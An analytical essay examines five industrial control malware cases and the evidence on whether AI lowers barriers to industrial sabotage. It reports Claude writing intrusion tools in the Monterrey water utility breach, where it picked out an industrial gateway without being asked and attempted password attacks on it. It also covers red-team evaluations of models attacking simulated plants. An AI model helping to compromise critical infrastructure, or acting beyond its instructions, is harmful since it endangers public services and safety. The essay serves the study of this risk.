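# What Stuxnet, Industroyer, TRISIS, Industroyer2 and Pipedream show about the barriers AI might lower

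## The five attacks and the stages of an industrial attack

Stuxnet, Industroyer, TRISIS, Industroyer2 and Pipedream are five malicious programs built to attack industrial control systems (ICS), which are the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process such as a power grid or a water plant. Investigators made them public between 2010 and 2022. Such programs are rare, so people who argue about whether artificial intelligence will make industrial sabotage easier keep returning to what it took to build these five and why most of them did no lasting damage.

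### How a control system works

In a boiler house that heats a hospital, sensors measure the pressure and temperature of the water, and actuators, here the fuel valve and the pumps, change them. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer, reads the sensors and commands the actuators. When the water runs cool, the PLC opens the fuel valve a little further. An operator follows the readings on a screen and can set a new target temperature. Engineers call this equipment and its networks operational technology (OT), as distinct from the office information technology (IT) that the hospital uses for email and payroll.

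A safety controller is a separate controller that shuts the process down when it becomes dangerous. It cuts off the boiler's fuel if the pressure passes a fixed limit, whatever the PLC is commanding. The boiler also has a spring-loaded relief valve, which contains no computer. *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning* (Cary and Cebul, 2020) points out that a hacker cannot reach that kind of protection.

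An intruder who seizes the PLC and orders the burner to full would probably cause only a shutdown and a morning without heat. To burst the boiler, the intruder would also have to get past the safety controller, the relief valve and the operator, and know how they fit together in this particular boiler house. This understanding of one plant's equipment, limits and protections is called process knowledge, and it does not transfer well to other plants. According to Cary and Cebul, a company that makes the same product in two factories may run them on very different control systems because the floor layout, local regulations and machine suppliers differ.

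### Two stages and three layers

The standard description of how such an attack unfolds is *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015). It adds a second stage to a model of ordinary computer intrusions that analysts at Lockheed Martin published in 2011.

Stage one is a conventional intrusion, close to espionage. The attackers research the target, get in, set up a way to control the systems they have entered, and then explore and copy out information. The office network may hold much of what they need to know about the industrial process. In stage two they use that information to develop an attack on one specific installation, test it on similar or identical equipment, and then deliver, install and trigger it. A long time can pass between the stages. The attackers do most of the development on their own premises, where the victim has little chance of noticing it.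 Testing is easier to detect because they may have to buy the physical equipment, and Assante and Lee suggest that governments could watch for unusual purchases.

An operation can stop after stage one. The campaign behind Havex, an espionage program, collected data from thousands of industrial sites over at least three years, and Assante and Lee knew of no documented second stage. Attackers can also skip much of the first stage if a plant has connected its controllers directly to the internet. The stages are not strictly separate, since clumsy exploration during the first can disrupt delicate equipment. Cary and Cebul cite a report that one Havex infection accidentally triggered an emergency shutdown in 2014.

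How difficult an attack is depends largely on its intended effect. Assante and Lee rate simple disruption, where the control system stops working, as much easier than manipulating a process in a planned way or keeping the option of striking the same target again.

*To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) divides an attack by place instead of by time. Its three layers are the IT layer, through which malware spreads; the control system layer, where it manipulates the process; and the physical layer, where the damage occurs. An attacker needs a separate weakness to exploit in each layer. In the physical layer, this must be a weakness in the machinery itself, not a software flaw. At the Iranian plant Langner studied, it was the fragility of fast-spinning centrifuge rotors.

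Together, the two models separate three kinds of work: breaking into a plant's systems and learning how the plant runs, writing software that can command its controllers, and causing lasting physical damage. A team can do the first two well and still fail at the third.

### The five attacks

**Stuxnet** came to light in 2010. It targeted the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where it was meant to damage centrifuges while hiding its presence. The security company Symantec found a sample from June 2009 in its archive, and Langner traces an earlier variant to 2007. An Iranian official blamed "Westerners". Press reports have long attributed the operation to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it.

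The familiar claim that Stuxnet destroyed 1,000 centrifuges combines a fairly solid estimate of how many were replaced with a plausible but unproven inference about the cause. In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010) concluded from international nuclear inspectors' reports that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. These machines broke often anyway, at rates of up to ten percent a year according to officials close to the inspectors. Albright and colleagues also considered faulty manufacture as a possible cause, and judged Stuxnet a reasonable explanation, though questions remained. They noted that the plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months but stayed well below what the centrifuges should have produced. Langner is more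 cautious, writing that nobody outside knew how many controllers Stuxnet had infected and that, in theory, the trouble at Natanz could have had an entirely different cause.

**Industroyer**, also called CRASHOVERRIDE, struck a transmission substation in Kyiv on 17 December 2016. Part of the city lost power for an hour, according to ESET, the Slovak security company that analysed the malware. The link to the blackout was still unconfirmed when ESET published its technical analysis, *WIN32/INDUSTROYER* (Cherepanov, 2017). The industrial security company Dragos confirmed it the same year in *CRASHOVERRIDE*. In 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks (U.S. Department of Justice, *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment*). Researchers call the group Sandworm. No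 court has tested the charges.

**TRISIS**, also called Triton, was the first malware to target a safety controller, according to Dragos' review of 2017, *Industrial Control System Threats*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns* (2022) describes an indictment of Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. Prosecutors allege that he and others broke into a foreign refinery between May and September 2017 and installed malware meant to stop its safety system from working. Hart Energy identifies the site as the Petro Rabigh complex in Saudi Arabia. The malware caused a fault, and the safety system shut the refinery down twice. Investigators at the security firm Mandiant, quoted in Security Affairs' *New Triton malware detected in attacks against a Critical Infrastructure operator*,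 judged with moderate confidence that the attackers caused the shutdown inadvertently while developing a way to cause physical damage.

With **Industroyer2**, Sandworm attacked the Ukrainian grid again, an attribution that ESET's *Industroyer2* (2022) makes with high confidence. The attackers had reworked the 2016 source code and scheduled the program to cut power from high-voltage substations on 8 April 2022, and a second program to erase its traces ten minutes later. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia attempts to hack Ukrainian energy provider* reports conflicting accounts of the result. Ukrainian officials said that the attackers disrupted the control system of one power station but that defenders prevented any outage, while leaked government documents described nine substations as temporarily shut down. MITRE ATT&CK's *Industroyer2* (2023), an entry in a widely used catalogue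 of attack techniques, lists no impact.

**Pipedream**, also called Incontroller, is a set of tools for taking over several makes of controller used in many industries. Four American agencies warned about it in April 2022 in CISA's *APT Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, but did not attribute it to a country. In *CHERNOVITE's PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)*, Dragos judged with high confidence that nobody had yet used it for destruction. In Security Management's *No Longer a PIPEDREAM*, Robert Lee, Dragos's chief executive and co-author of the two-stage model, called it the work of a state actor, apparently aimed first at liquefied natural gas and electricity. Mandiant told Cybersecurity Dive that it could not definitively attribute the tools, but that the activity fitted Russia's historic interest in control systems.

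| Malware | Date | Target | Attributed actor | Intended effect | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | Earliest known variant 2007; public in 2010 | Natanz enrichment plant, Iran | Unacknowledged; press reports name the United States and Israel | Covert damage to centrifuges | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced; Stuxnet's share unclear |
| Industroyer | 17 December 2016 | Transmission substation, Kyiv | Sandworm (GRU Unit 74455) | Power cut | About an hour's blackout in part of the city |
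| TRISIS | May–September 2017 | Refinery, Saudi Arabia | Employee of a Russian defence ministry institute, and others | Disabled safety system, opening the way to physical damage | Two emergency shutdowns |
| Industroyer2 | 8 April 2022 | High-voltage substations, Ukraine | Sandworm | Power cut | No outage, officials said; leaked documents describe nine substations briefly shut down |
| Pipedream | Public in April 2022 | No known victim; apparently gas and electricity first | Probably a state; no country confirmed | Disruption, possibly destruction | No known destructive use |

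Lasting damage appears in one row only, and that is the row where cause and effect are hardest to connect.

### What the record can prove

A successful attack proves that its makers had enough people, time and knowledge, but not that they needed all of it. The evidence links all five operations to states, with varying confidence. That fits equally well with only states being able to carry out such attacks and with only states having a reason to. Specialists disagree, and five cases cannot settle the question. Langner holds that an attack of this type does not require a nation's resources, because Stuxnet's tactics were generic even though its target was unique. Cary and Cebul regard the uniqueness of each plant as a natural barrier to repeating an attack elsewhere. The failures are more informative here. In the TRISIS attack, a team apparently backed by a state institute worked for months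 and still tripped the safety system it meant to disable, so such backing evidently did not guarantee success.

Estimates of the effort behind these attacks have a weaker basis than they appear to, because most are inferred from recovered code. Symantec's announcement of its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2010) put the core team at five to ten people working for six months. That figure left out management, quality assurance, the staff who would have set up test systems to mirror the target, and any earlier intelligence work. Symantec's analysts also acknowledged that the controller code set values at certain addresses, but nothing in it identified the equipment there as a pump, a centrifuge or a conveyor belt. Code that does not identify the target is a poor guide to how much effort went into learning about it. Cherepanov's view that nobody was likely to have written and tested Industroyer without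 access to specialised equipment is a reasonable expert judgement of the same sort, made without observing the attackers' laboratory.

Pipedream is not known to have been used destructively, and according to the official account, defenders caught Industroyer2 before it cut any power. Both are good evidence of what their makers could write, but they give little indication of whether the code would have worked in a live plant.

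The known cases also leave out any operations that nobody found. Someone uploaded the 2007 variant of Stuxnet to a public malware-scanning service, and according to Langner no antivirus company understood it at the time. Assante and Lee say the industry has little view of its own networks and little forensic evidence after a breach. Dragos counted Pipedream as only the seventh known malware specific to control systems. The five attacks covered here used five of the seven, and Havex, which gathered information, is one of the other two.

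A list of specially built malware leaves out even some known attacks. Cherepanov notes that the Ukrainian blackout of December 2015 involved ordinary remote-access software. Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) found that Sandworm caused another outage in late 2022, probably by tripping a substation's breakers with functions already in the victim's control system. A reader who knew only the five attacks would overestimate how much custom software it takes to cause a blackout.

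### Two kinds of uplift

Uplift is how much AI increases what an attacker can do, or reduces the time and skill needed, compared with working without it. A novice without AI can still use a search engine and read published malware analyses, so an AI system that only repeats that information adds little.

AI helps a novice if it makes possible an attack that was out of reach. An expert team could perhaps have managed the attack anyway, so AI helps it by letting it use fewer people, finish sooner or fail less often. Evidence for one kind of help is not evidence for the other. In 2020, Cary and Cebul predicted that machine-learning models of an industrial process would let advanced attackers rehearse and so fail less often, but would not help weaker ones. AI systems could not yet carry out long software tasks on their own, so the prediction needs testing against what has happened since.

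Pipedream is an example of novice uplift without AI. The American agencies warned that its modules let lower-skilled operators imitate the capabilities of higher-skilled ones. Someone with expertise had already done the difficult programming and packaged it. But the tools work only once the operator has access to the plant's OT network, and Dragos added that the possible harm depends on the target and its environment. The package made the programming easier but left the other work about as hard as before.

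Expert uplift could be more dangerous than novice uplift, even though it is harder to see. According to Cary and Cebul, an error in the TRISIS code kept the attackers from controlling the refinery's safety system, which would have given them the chance to do physical damage. Help in finding that error would have been more useful to them than any amount of beginner's instruction. Which kinds of work were scarce for the people behind these five operations, and which of those can AI now supply?

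## Getting in and learning the plant

The control network at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so Stuxnet's makers needed somebody to carry the malware in. Langner concluded that the earlier variant had to arrive by hand, most likely on an engineer's portable computer or a memory stick. The later variant could copy itself between machines, and in his account it travelled with contractors, who were easier to infect than the plant and were allowed on site. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch intelligence had recruited an Iranian engineer, who visited the plant posing as a mechanic, gathered details of its systems and then helped to get the malware inside. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* identified the agent as a Dutch engineer instead. Both accounts depend heavily on unnamed intelligence sources.

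Stuxnet's attackers also had to know the plant. Symantec's analysts reasoned that they must have had its design documents, which an insider or an earlier piece of malware could have stolen. Cary and Cebul treat Stuxnet as the standard case of full comprehension, where attackers identify each piece of equipment beforehand and program every step of the attack. They call this the most strenuous and most assured way to prepare.

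Industroyer's makers managed with less information about their target than Stuxnet's. According to Cary and Cebul, two of Industroyer's modules relied on information from the attackers' first strike on Ukraine's grid in 2015. Another two filled gaps in that information by guessing the names of devices on the network until they found real ones. So in 2016, a program without any AI was already using automatic search to do some of what Stuxnet's makers had done by spying. That was enough to open breakers, but it would have been much less useful for wearing out a particular machine without anyone noticing.

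Published estimates of how long the TRISIS intruders were inside the network range from months to years, mostly because they count from different starting points. The American indictment covers only five months. The security firm FireEye reported in 2019 that the intruders had spent almost a year in the target company's networks before they reached the workstation that managed the safety controllers. In the same year, Martin Giles wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that investigators had found signs of them in the corporate network from 2014. Prosecutors allege that the same group researched similar refineries in the United States in 2018 and tried to break into the company that owned them, but failed despite its experience at the TRISIS refinery.

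ESET found that Industroyer2's makers had written the details of the target's equipment into the program. It therefore did no searching, and they had to rebuild it for each victim. They must have had those details before they compiled the program. Its timestamp gives the date as 23 March 2022, sixteen days before the planned blackout. Ukraine's computer emergency response team dated the break-in to February 2022 at the latest. It is not publicly known whether the details came from that intrusion or an earlier one. Two months would be quick, but Sandworm had been attacking Ukraine's grid since 2015 and had earlier work to draw on.

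Nothing comparable exists for Pipedream. With no known victim, there is no break-in to study and no time inside to measure.

Cary and Cebul put the longest stay inside a network before a past industrial attack at about seven months, without saying which attack they mean. Attackers spend some of that time waiting for an order, so such figures don't show how many months of work AI could save. SANS, a security training organisation, writes in a summary of Dragos' review of 2025 that intent often precedes action by months.

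### The Monterrey intrusion

The best-documented case of AI in this part of an attack comes from a water and drainage utility serving Monterrey, Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unidentified intruder broke into several Mexican government organisations. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) puts the number at nine, while Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* puts it at eleven plus the utility. Gambit Security recovered a large collection of the intruder's materials and asked Dragos to examine those about the utility.

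Dragos' *AI in the Breach* examines more than 350 recovered files, most of them attack scripts written by AI. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude to plan the intrusion and to write and run the tools, and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data and turn it into structured reports in Spanish. Claude's main program had 17,000 lines and 49 modules, and Claude kept fixing it as the intruder reported failures. None of the techniques in the program were new. Dragos estimates that work that normally takes days or weeks took hours.

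The intruder got into the utility's office network in January 2026 and told Claude to survey it. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion* reports that the instruction did not mention industrial equipment. Claude found a server running an industrial gateway, a platform that passes data between the office network and the control systems and lets staff monitor and control equipment through a web page. It identified the platform's purpose, rated it a high-value target because it served critical infrastructure, and found that a single password protected it. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated guesses, all of which failed. The intruder gave up on the gateway and went back to stealing data. Dragos found no evidence that anyone had reached a control system or even seen one.

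Dragos and SecurityWeek agree that Claude picked out the gateway without being asked. Dragos also stresses the model's independence in the attempt to get through it, but Help Net Security writes that the intruder told Claude to attack.

A reasonably well-chosen password stopped the attempt, so Monterrey is evidence only about finding the entry point to a control system. An intruder who had worked with such systems would also have recognised the gateway, though more slowly. This one had shown no knowledge of OT. WaterISAC's *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026), an alert from the American water sector's information-sharing body, concludes that AI is widening the pool of people who can target control systems. That seems right for this early step, because many criminals break into office networks and most of them would not recognise an industrial gateway.

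Help Net Security goes further and says that a model able to recognise and explain a gateway supplies "exactly the ingredient that has been rationing this class of attack". But the same article describes that ingredient as engineering knowledge of how a particular machine breaks, and Claude supplied none of that in Monterrey. It identified the type of product it had found, which the manufacturer's published manuals cover. Dragos says that current models provide no new capabilities specific to industrial systems, and it gains little from playing the threat down because it sells monitoring for industrial networks.

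### What the tests measured

Frenos, a company that sells security testing for industrial networks, published a much larger experiment in October 2026. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Frenos researchers gave ten models information about possible targets and asked them to work out the steps to a given objective. Of the nearly 17,000 tests, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan. Three models succeeded in about 90% of their attempts. Three others that Frenos also placed at the frontier succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9%. The best American model with freely downloadable weights reached 5.2%, and the best foreign one reached 36.2%.

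Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot tell whether the weaker frontier models were unable to plan an attack or declined to. The difference matters because a refusal is a much less durable barrier than an inability. Nobody carried out the plans, and the models were given the target information that the makers of Stuxnet and TRISIS had to put so much effort into collecting. The 90% is best read as a measure of how well a model reasons from good information about the target. It probably understates even that, because Frenos used a simple set-up, and its co-founder Harry Thomas said that a better one could have given the models a bigger advantage.

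The consultancy Booz Allen tested the step that Frenos left out. Pogorelec (2026), in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set*, describes a laboratory in Virginia with hundreds of office and industrial devices, divided into protective zones like those of a working factory. The models received the network's boundaries but no engineering documents, and still mapped the network. One model detected a device repeating an unanswered request, identified it as a protective relay, which trips breakers when it senses an electrical fault, and flagged it as critical to safety. In one run, a model went from the perimeter to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. Firewalls and segmentation slowed the models, but the models often found another route, mostly by using default passwords and the devices' own protocols. Pogorelec compares the work to days of effort by several specialists.

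Unlike a working plant, a laboratory has no night staff who might notice something odd, and its wiring hasn't been altered over thirty years. Still, the laboratory result is the clearest evidence that AI can replace skilled labour in surveying an industrial network once an attacker has access.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked progress over a longer period using Cooling Tower, its seven-step simulated attack on an industrial control system. In *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which covers models released up to February 2026, the most recent models completed 1.2 to 1.4 steps on average and never more than three. The Decoder reported that the next models, GPT-5.5 and an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, both got stuck in the office-network steps, before they reached the control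 system. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to solve Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Nobody defends the simulated network, and the model starts with access to it.

The institute's best result since then was on an office network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models took over a simulated research company with much stronger protections, whose designers had deliberately left no way through. Both models succeeded in every run they completed, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. According to Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed 15.4 hours and $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were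 watching, and a mistake in the network's router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

Zero Energy contains no pumps or controllers, but it is relevant to industrial attacks because models had been failing at the office-network steps in Cooling Tower, and the TRISIS intruders apparently began in the office network. If a model can get through a hardened office network for a few hundred dollars, the first part of such an operation no longer needs a team of skilled intruders, at least where nobody is monitoring the network. AISI did not measure how much the same models would help a human attacker, who might steer them past the points where they get stuck.

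### Controllers that anyone can reach

One objection is that many plants no longer have this barrier. If a controller accepts connections from anyone on the internet, an intruder can reach it without the help of a Dutch agent or a language model.

The events of 2026 support this. American agencies have tracked a group they believe is linked to Iran, which has been entering PLCs in government facilities, water systems and the energy sector since at least March. Help Net Security reports that the intruders needed no software flaw, because the controllers accepted connections from the manufacturer's ordinary configuration software. In early August, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states reported intrusions aimed at their PLCs (Greig, 2026, *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools in attacks*). By mid-October, Pogorelec writes, attackers had disrupted water and wastewater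 utilities in at least seven states over six months, causing flooding and loss of pressure.

Brian Proctor, the chief executive of Frenos, told Greig that most users of exposed controllers do not know about the exposure, because an outside supplier introduced it. People are looking for such equipment. Between September and November 2025, the network company Cato Networks counted 14,426 internet addresses in 70 countries that had received automated requests to read data from industrial equipment. Attempts to change values all came from a single machine.

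So the objection holds for a poorly protected water utility, where AI adds little to access because attackers had little to overcome. The reports of these intrusions do not attribute anyone's access to AI, although a federal advisory in August warned of AI-generated scripts aimed at one manufacturer's controllers. AI could matter more when there are many targets. A small group can reach thousands of exposed controllers but cannot study them all. A model could sort through them and pick out those that belong to something important, much as Claude did with the servers in Monterrey.

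Exposure can also reveal some information about the plant. The FBI found that the intruders had copied project files from the controllers. These files contain the program a controller runs and often labels for the equipment connected to it. With a model, an attacker can quickly read such a file and learn how the engineers meant the process to run. That is useful, but a pump's program contains little information about the condition of the pipe.

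Proctor calls this kind of reconnaissance the first half of an operation and says "the second half is cheap once the first half is done". TRISIS is a counterexample, because its makers had finished their reconnaissance and still failed. Proctor's remark fits better when attackers want only to stop a pump or blank a screen.

### Knowledge outside the network

Cary and Cebul list what an attacker would have to know to burst a section of pipeline: how much pressure it would take, where the section is on the network, which pumps serve it, how those pumps receive commands, and which safety features could prevent the burst. This information comes from different places. A model that has entered the network can map the equipment and read the manufacturers' manuals faster than an engineer could. But the pressure an ageing pipe can tolerate may appear only in an inspection report, and a mechanical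 relief valve may not appear on the network.

Such records are less safe than they used to be if they are digital. Many plants keep a data historian, a database of past sensor readings and commands, and Cary and Cebul recommended in 2020 that owners guard it more closely because attackers could use its contents to model the process. Attackers used to need a willing engineer to go through years of readings and maintenance files, but a model can now do much of that reading if someone has stolen the files.

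An AI model cannot read a drawing in a filing cabinet or ask a shift supervisor which alarms the staff ignore. AI might help an intruder write to an employee or break into a contractor's laptop, but someone still has to carry that laptop into a site like Natanz, knowingly or not. Stuxnet's makers apparently had such people, and Sandworm had years of earlier intrusions into Ukraine's grid. A model provides neither, and a state intelligence service is far more likely than a novice to have them already.

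## Writing software that controllers obey

A substation breaker will often open in response to any correctly formatted message. ESET (2017) explains that engineers designed the power grid's industrial protocols without built-in security decades ago, when they expected control systems to stay isolated from the outside world. Industroyer's makers therefore had to write software that used the protocols correctly, much as a control room's own software does, rather than find a flaw in them. How hard that is depends mostly on whether the message format is public and whether software for it already exists.

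### The work behind the five attacks

Stuxnet probably took the most programming. Symantec called it incredibly large and mostly free of bugs, and estimated that it took five to ten core developers six months. In the longer version of its dossier, Symantec wrote only that the work "may have taken" that much. Stuxnet changed the code on the controllers and hid the changes from anyone who inspected it. Because the control network was offline, Stuxnet's makers had to build in everything the sabotage required. They also needed a copy of the plant's control hardware to test it on.

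Stuxnet is well known for using software flaws that the maker did not know of when attackers first used them. Symantec counted four that Microsoft had not yet fixed. Two helped Stuxnet spread from computer to computer, and two gave it more control over a computer it had entered. They helped it reach the machines that engineers used to program the controllers, but none of the four was in a controller. Not all of them were entirely new, since other malware had used one in November 2008 and a security magazine had published details of another in April 2009, both before the earliest sample that Symantec found. The four flaws are therefore evidence of how much trouble the attackers took to reach the controllers, but we can learn little from them about how hard the controllers were to command.

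Industroyer's makers had to handle more kinds of equipment. A substation can contain devices of different ages and makes, and a device that expects one protocol ignores commands in another. Industroyer therefore had four modules, each for a different protocol, and a core program through which the attackers could manage them remotely. ESET found that the modules showed deep knowledge of control systems. But all four protocols followed published standards, so anyone willing to study could acquire much of that knowledge. ESET describes only one flaw that the package exploited. It had already been catalogued, and a separate tool used it to make one type of protective relay stop responding.

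The developers of TRISIS had no published standard to follow, because the refinery's safety controllers communicated with the engineers' software in a proprietary format with no public documentation. FireEye inferred in December 2017 that the attackers had worked out the format themselves. They installed the malware soon after reaching the safety system, so FireEye concluded that they had built and tested it beforehand, using hardware and software that are not widely available. The manufacturer said in early 2018 that the malware had also exploited a previously unknown flaw in the controller. The attackers still made the coding error that Cary and Cebul blame for the attack's failure. Building such malware requires people who can reverse-engineer an undocumented product, and much of what they learn does not apply to another manufacturer's safety controller.

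### Savings without AI

Industroyer2 apparently needed much less new programming. Its makers reworked the 2016 source code and, ESET found, kept only one of the four protocols. Industrial Cyber's *INDUSTROYER.V2 malware allows hackers to embed customized configurations that modify behavior* reports Mandiant's view that this was the first time anyone had reused the code of a widely known industrial attack against a new victim.

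ESET stresses that attackers must rebuild the redesigned program for each victim, while Mandiant says that building in the target's details made the attack easier to repeat. Both can be right, since rebuilding such a program is quick for anyone who already has the details. But reuse also made the second Industroyer easier to detect, because some of the detection rules Mandiant had written for the first also caught it.

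Pipedream's makers built their expertise into tools that others could use. According to the 2022 advisory from CISA and other agencies, the tools targeted controllers from two manufacturers and servers that use a shared standard for exchanging industrial data. A command screen imitated the interface of the device under attack, and the modules could find devices, copy or replace their contents and change their settings. One module might also have worked on other manufacturers' controllers that run the same software. The agencies warned, based on the tools' design, that lower-skilled operators could use them, but did not report that any had.

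Proska and colleagues investigated Sandworm's next blackout for Mandiant. The attackers needed even less custom software this time because they probably used the control system's own software. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian APT Sandworm Disrupted Power in Ukraine Using Novel OT Techniques* dates the intrusion to June 2022 or earlier and the power cut to 10 October. Two days later the attackers erased data, apparently to hinder the investigation.

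Help Net Security's *Sandworm hackers incapacitated Ukrainian power grid amid missile strike* reports that Mandiant thought the industrial part of the attack might have taken "as little as two months" to develop. That part may have been ready three weeks before the blackout, which coincided with missile strikes on Ukrainian cities. Mandiant also judged that using lighter, more generic tools had probably saved the attackers time and resources.

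In six years, Sandworm went from using four protocol modules to one, and then to none. The attack with the least custom software caused an undisputed outage and took place before ChatGPT's release. Estimates of how much labour AI saves should use those two months as the baseline, rather than Stuxnet's six months and five to ten developers.

### Scripts written with AI

The American government's strongest statement on the subject is *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory that the National Security Agency issued in August with four other agencies. It describes unnamed attackers searching the internet for Siemens controllers. The attackers use AI to write scripts that can read and change a controller's memory and program, and they disguise the scripts as ordinary monitoring software. They have been testing and refining these scripts against particular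 controller models. The agencies think the attackers are probably preparing for later disruption, but report no physical effect so far.

The advisory then says that AI is "dramatically reducing the technical expertise and time required" to develop such tools. It gives no measurement, such as hours saved or a comparison with attackers who worked without AI, and does not explain how the agencies knew that AI had written the scripts. The claim also concerns a case that favours the attackers, who use public information about known weaknesses to target controllers that are exposed to the internet and run outdated software or have default passwords. Their scripts rely on free software that handles the manufacturer's protocol, so other people had already done much of the difficult work.

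The claim may still be true. Someone who could not program would have had little use for that free software, but a model can now write the script that connects it to a target. A model would help Sandworm much less, because it had its own programmers. Some of the targeted controllers have built-in safety functions, the kind of equipment that TRISIS's makers had to study closely. The advisory does not say whether any script worked on one of these.

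*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) came closer to measuring what the agencies assert. The researchers, at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, wrote 81 tasks about digital substations. Thirty concern configuration files, 30 concern recorded network traffic, and the other 21 require a model to work with a live device over the network, often by changing a setting or opening a breaker. When a task calls for such a change, the researchers' software checks the device itself, so a model cannot pass by claiming success. The devices were software imitations.

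The researchers ran the live tasks once with general computing tools and once with specialised tools, which turn the substation protocols into simple functions that a model can call.

| Model | Live tasks solved, general tools | Live tasks solved, specialised tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 60.1% | 98.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 48.3% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5 nano | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 31.2% | 82.6% |
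| Qwen3.5 | 25.5% | 82.4% |

Qwen3.5, a Chinese model with freely downloadable weights, did far better with the specialised tools than GPT-5.1 did without them. The agencies expected Pipedream to help its users in much the same way. In both cases, experts had built their knowledge of the protocols into a package, so its users needed less of that knowledge themselves. The small gain for GPT-5 nano suggests that the user still needs some ability. AI adds the possibility that a strong coding model could write such a package itself. The scripts in the August advisory, which combine a model's code with free protocol software, look like a step in that direction.

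The paper has no human comparison, so it does not show how much time a model would save an engineer. It also reports that the models struggled to make targeted changes to live devices. That is hard to reconcile with the 98.1% score unless the statement refers mainly to the runs without specialised tools. GPT-5.1 typically took 25 seconds and cost three cents per task. It is now more than a generation old, so these scores probably understate what current models can do.

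### Claude and a closed controller

On 1 September 2026, Jones (2026) reported in *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* that Claude could help hackers attack controllers of a kind that water utilities use. The test was narrower than that suggests, because it examined whether Claude could adapt a working attack on one model of controller to a similar model from the same manufacturer. Forescout, a security company, had already written the original attack, which used a known flaw to run the attacker's own code. Its researchers gave Claude that attack, a copy of the second model's internal software and a real controller to experiment on. Claude had neither the source code nor any direct way to watch the controller's memory.

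Claude crashed the controller, but making it run chosen code took much longer. Claude followed false leads, and several sessions reached the model's text limit before anyone had found the problem. The researchers switched to a stronger Claude model, showed it where the flaw was, steered it away from dead ends and helped it read parts of the controller's software. The final stage alone took 8 hours and 32 minutes over several days and cost $535.74 in fees. Once Claude understood the obstacle, it wrote two working versions of the attack in 12 minutes.

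The team then tried to turn the attack into a tool for controlling the device remotely. One of Claude's attempts wrote to the wrong part of memory and permanently disabled the controller.

Forescout concedes that the same researcher might have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI, and still had a working controller. The test is therefore weak evidence that AI helps experts, and no evidence that it helps novices, who could not have given Claude the help it needed. It does show that Claude could do a good deal of work on closed equipment. In an early session, Claude also found what may be a separate, previously unknown flaw. The researchers used Claude 4.6 models, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger ones, so Claude would probably need less help now.

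The ruined controller supports Cherepanov's view that such work needs specialised equipment. Attackers who practise in this way need spare controllers. If they practise on the victim's controllers, they may get only one attempt and will probably be noticed. These risks matter less to an attacker who only wants to cause trouble. As Sabin points out, industrial systems can react badly to unexpected commands, so even a failed attack might interrupt a service.

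### Does expertise still matter?

If a model can write the commands, expertise may no longer be the barrier. The August advisory says AI-assisted development is lowering the technical barriers to industrial attacks. CritBench supports this for equipment that follows published standards, and its cheapest runs cost less than a cent. A small group no longer needs to hire someone who knows a substation protocol well.

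Sceptics can reply that common, well-documented controllers are the easy case. Models have had manuals, standards and other people's code to learn from, and free software often handles the protocol for them. Keppler and colleagues acknowledge that their imitation devices are no substitute for research on manufacturers' proprietary software. Forescout's controller was a harder case, and Claude needed an expert's help with it even though it had a working attack on a closely related controller to copy. The makers of TRISIS are not known to have had a comparable attack to copy. None of these tests required a model to work out an undocumented safety protocol from scratch.

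The sceptics are right about how far the evidence reaches, but the easy case, a familiar and exposed controller, is common in real plants. Attackers who don't mind which water utility they disrupt can choose one with such a controller, and a lack of programming skill now does little to stop them. An unusual controller still gives some protection to a plant that attackers have singled out, as they did the refinery. How long that protection lasts depends on how soon models can work without the help that Forescout's researchers gave them. But states are the attackers most likely to single out a plant, and they can already provide that help themselves.

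## Causing lasting physical damage

A controller can accept an intruder's command and undo it a moment later, because its program runs in a continuous cycle and sends new commands each time. If an intruder switches off the pump that drains a tank, the program may switch it back on in the next cycle, or close the inlet once the level rises. The intruder may also have changed a value that has no effect on the tank.

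Cary and Cebul point out that attackers who manipulate the process must keep the plant's staff from stopping them in time. The attackers can blank the operators' screens, but then they must do the damage quickly, because a blank screen shows that something is wrong. False readings give them more time but are harder to keep up, since operators go on giving commands and may investigate if the plant does not respond.

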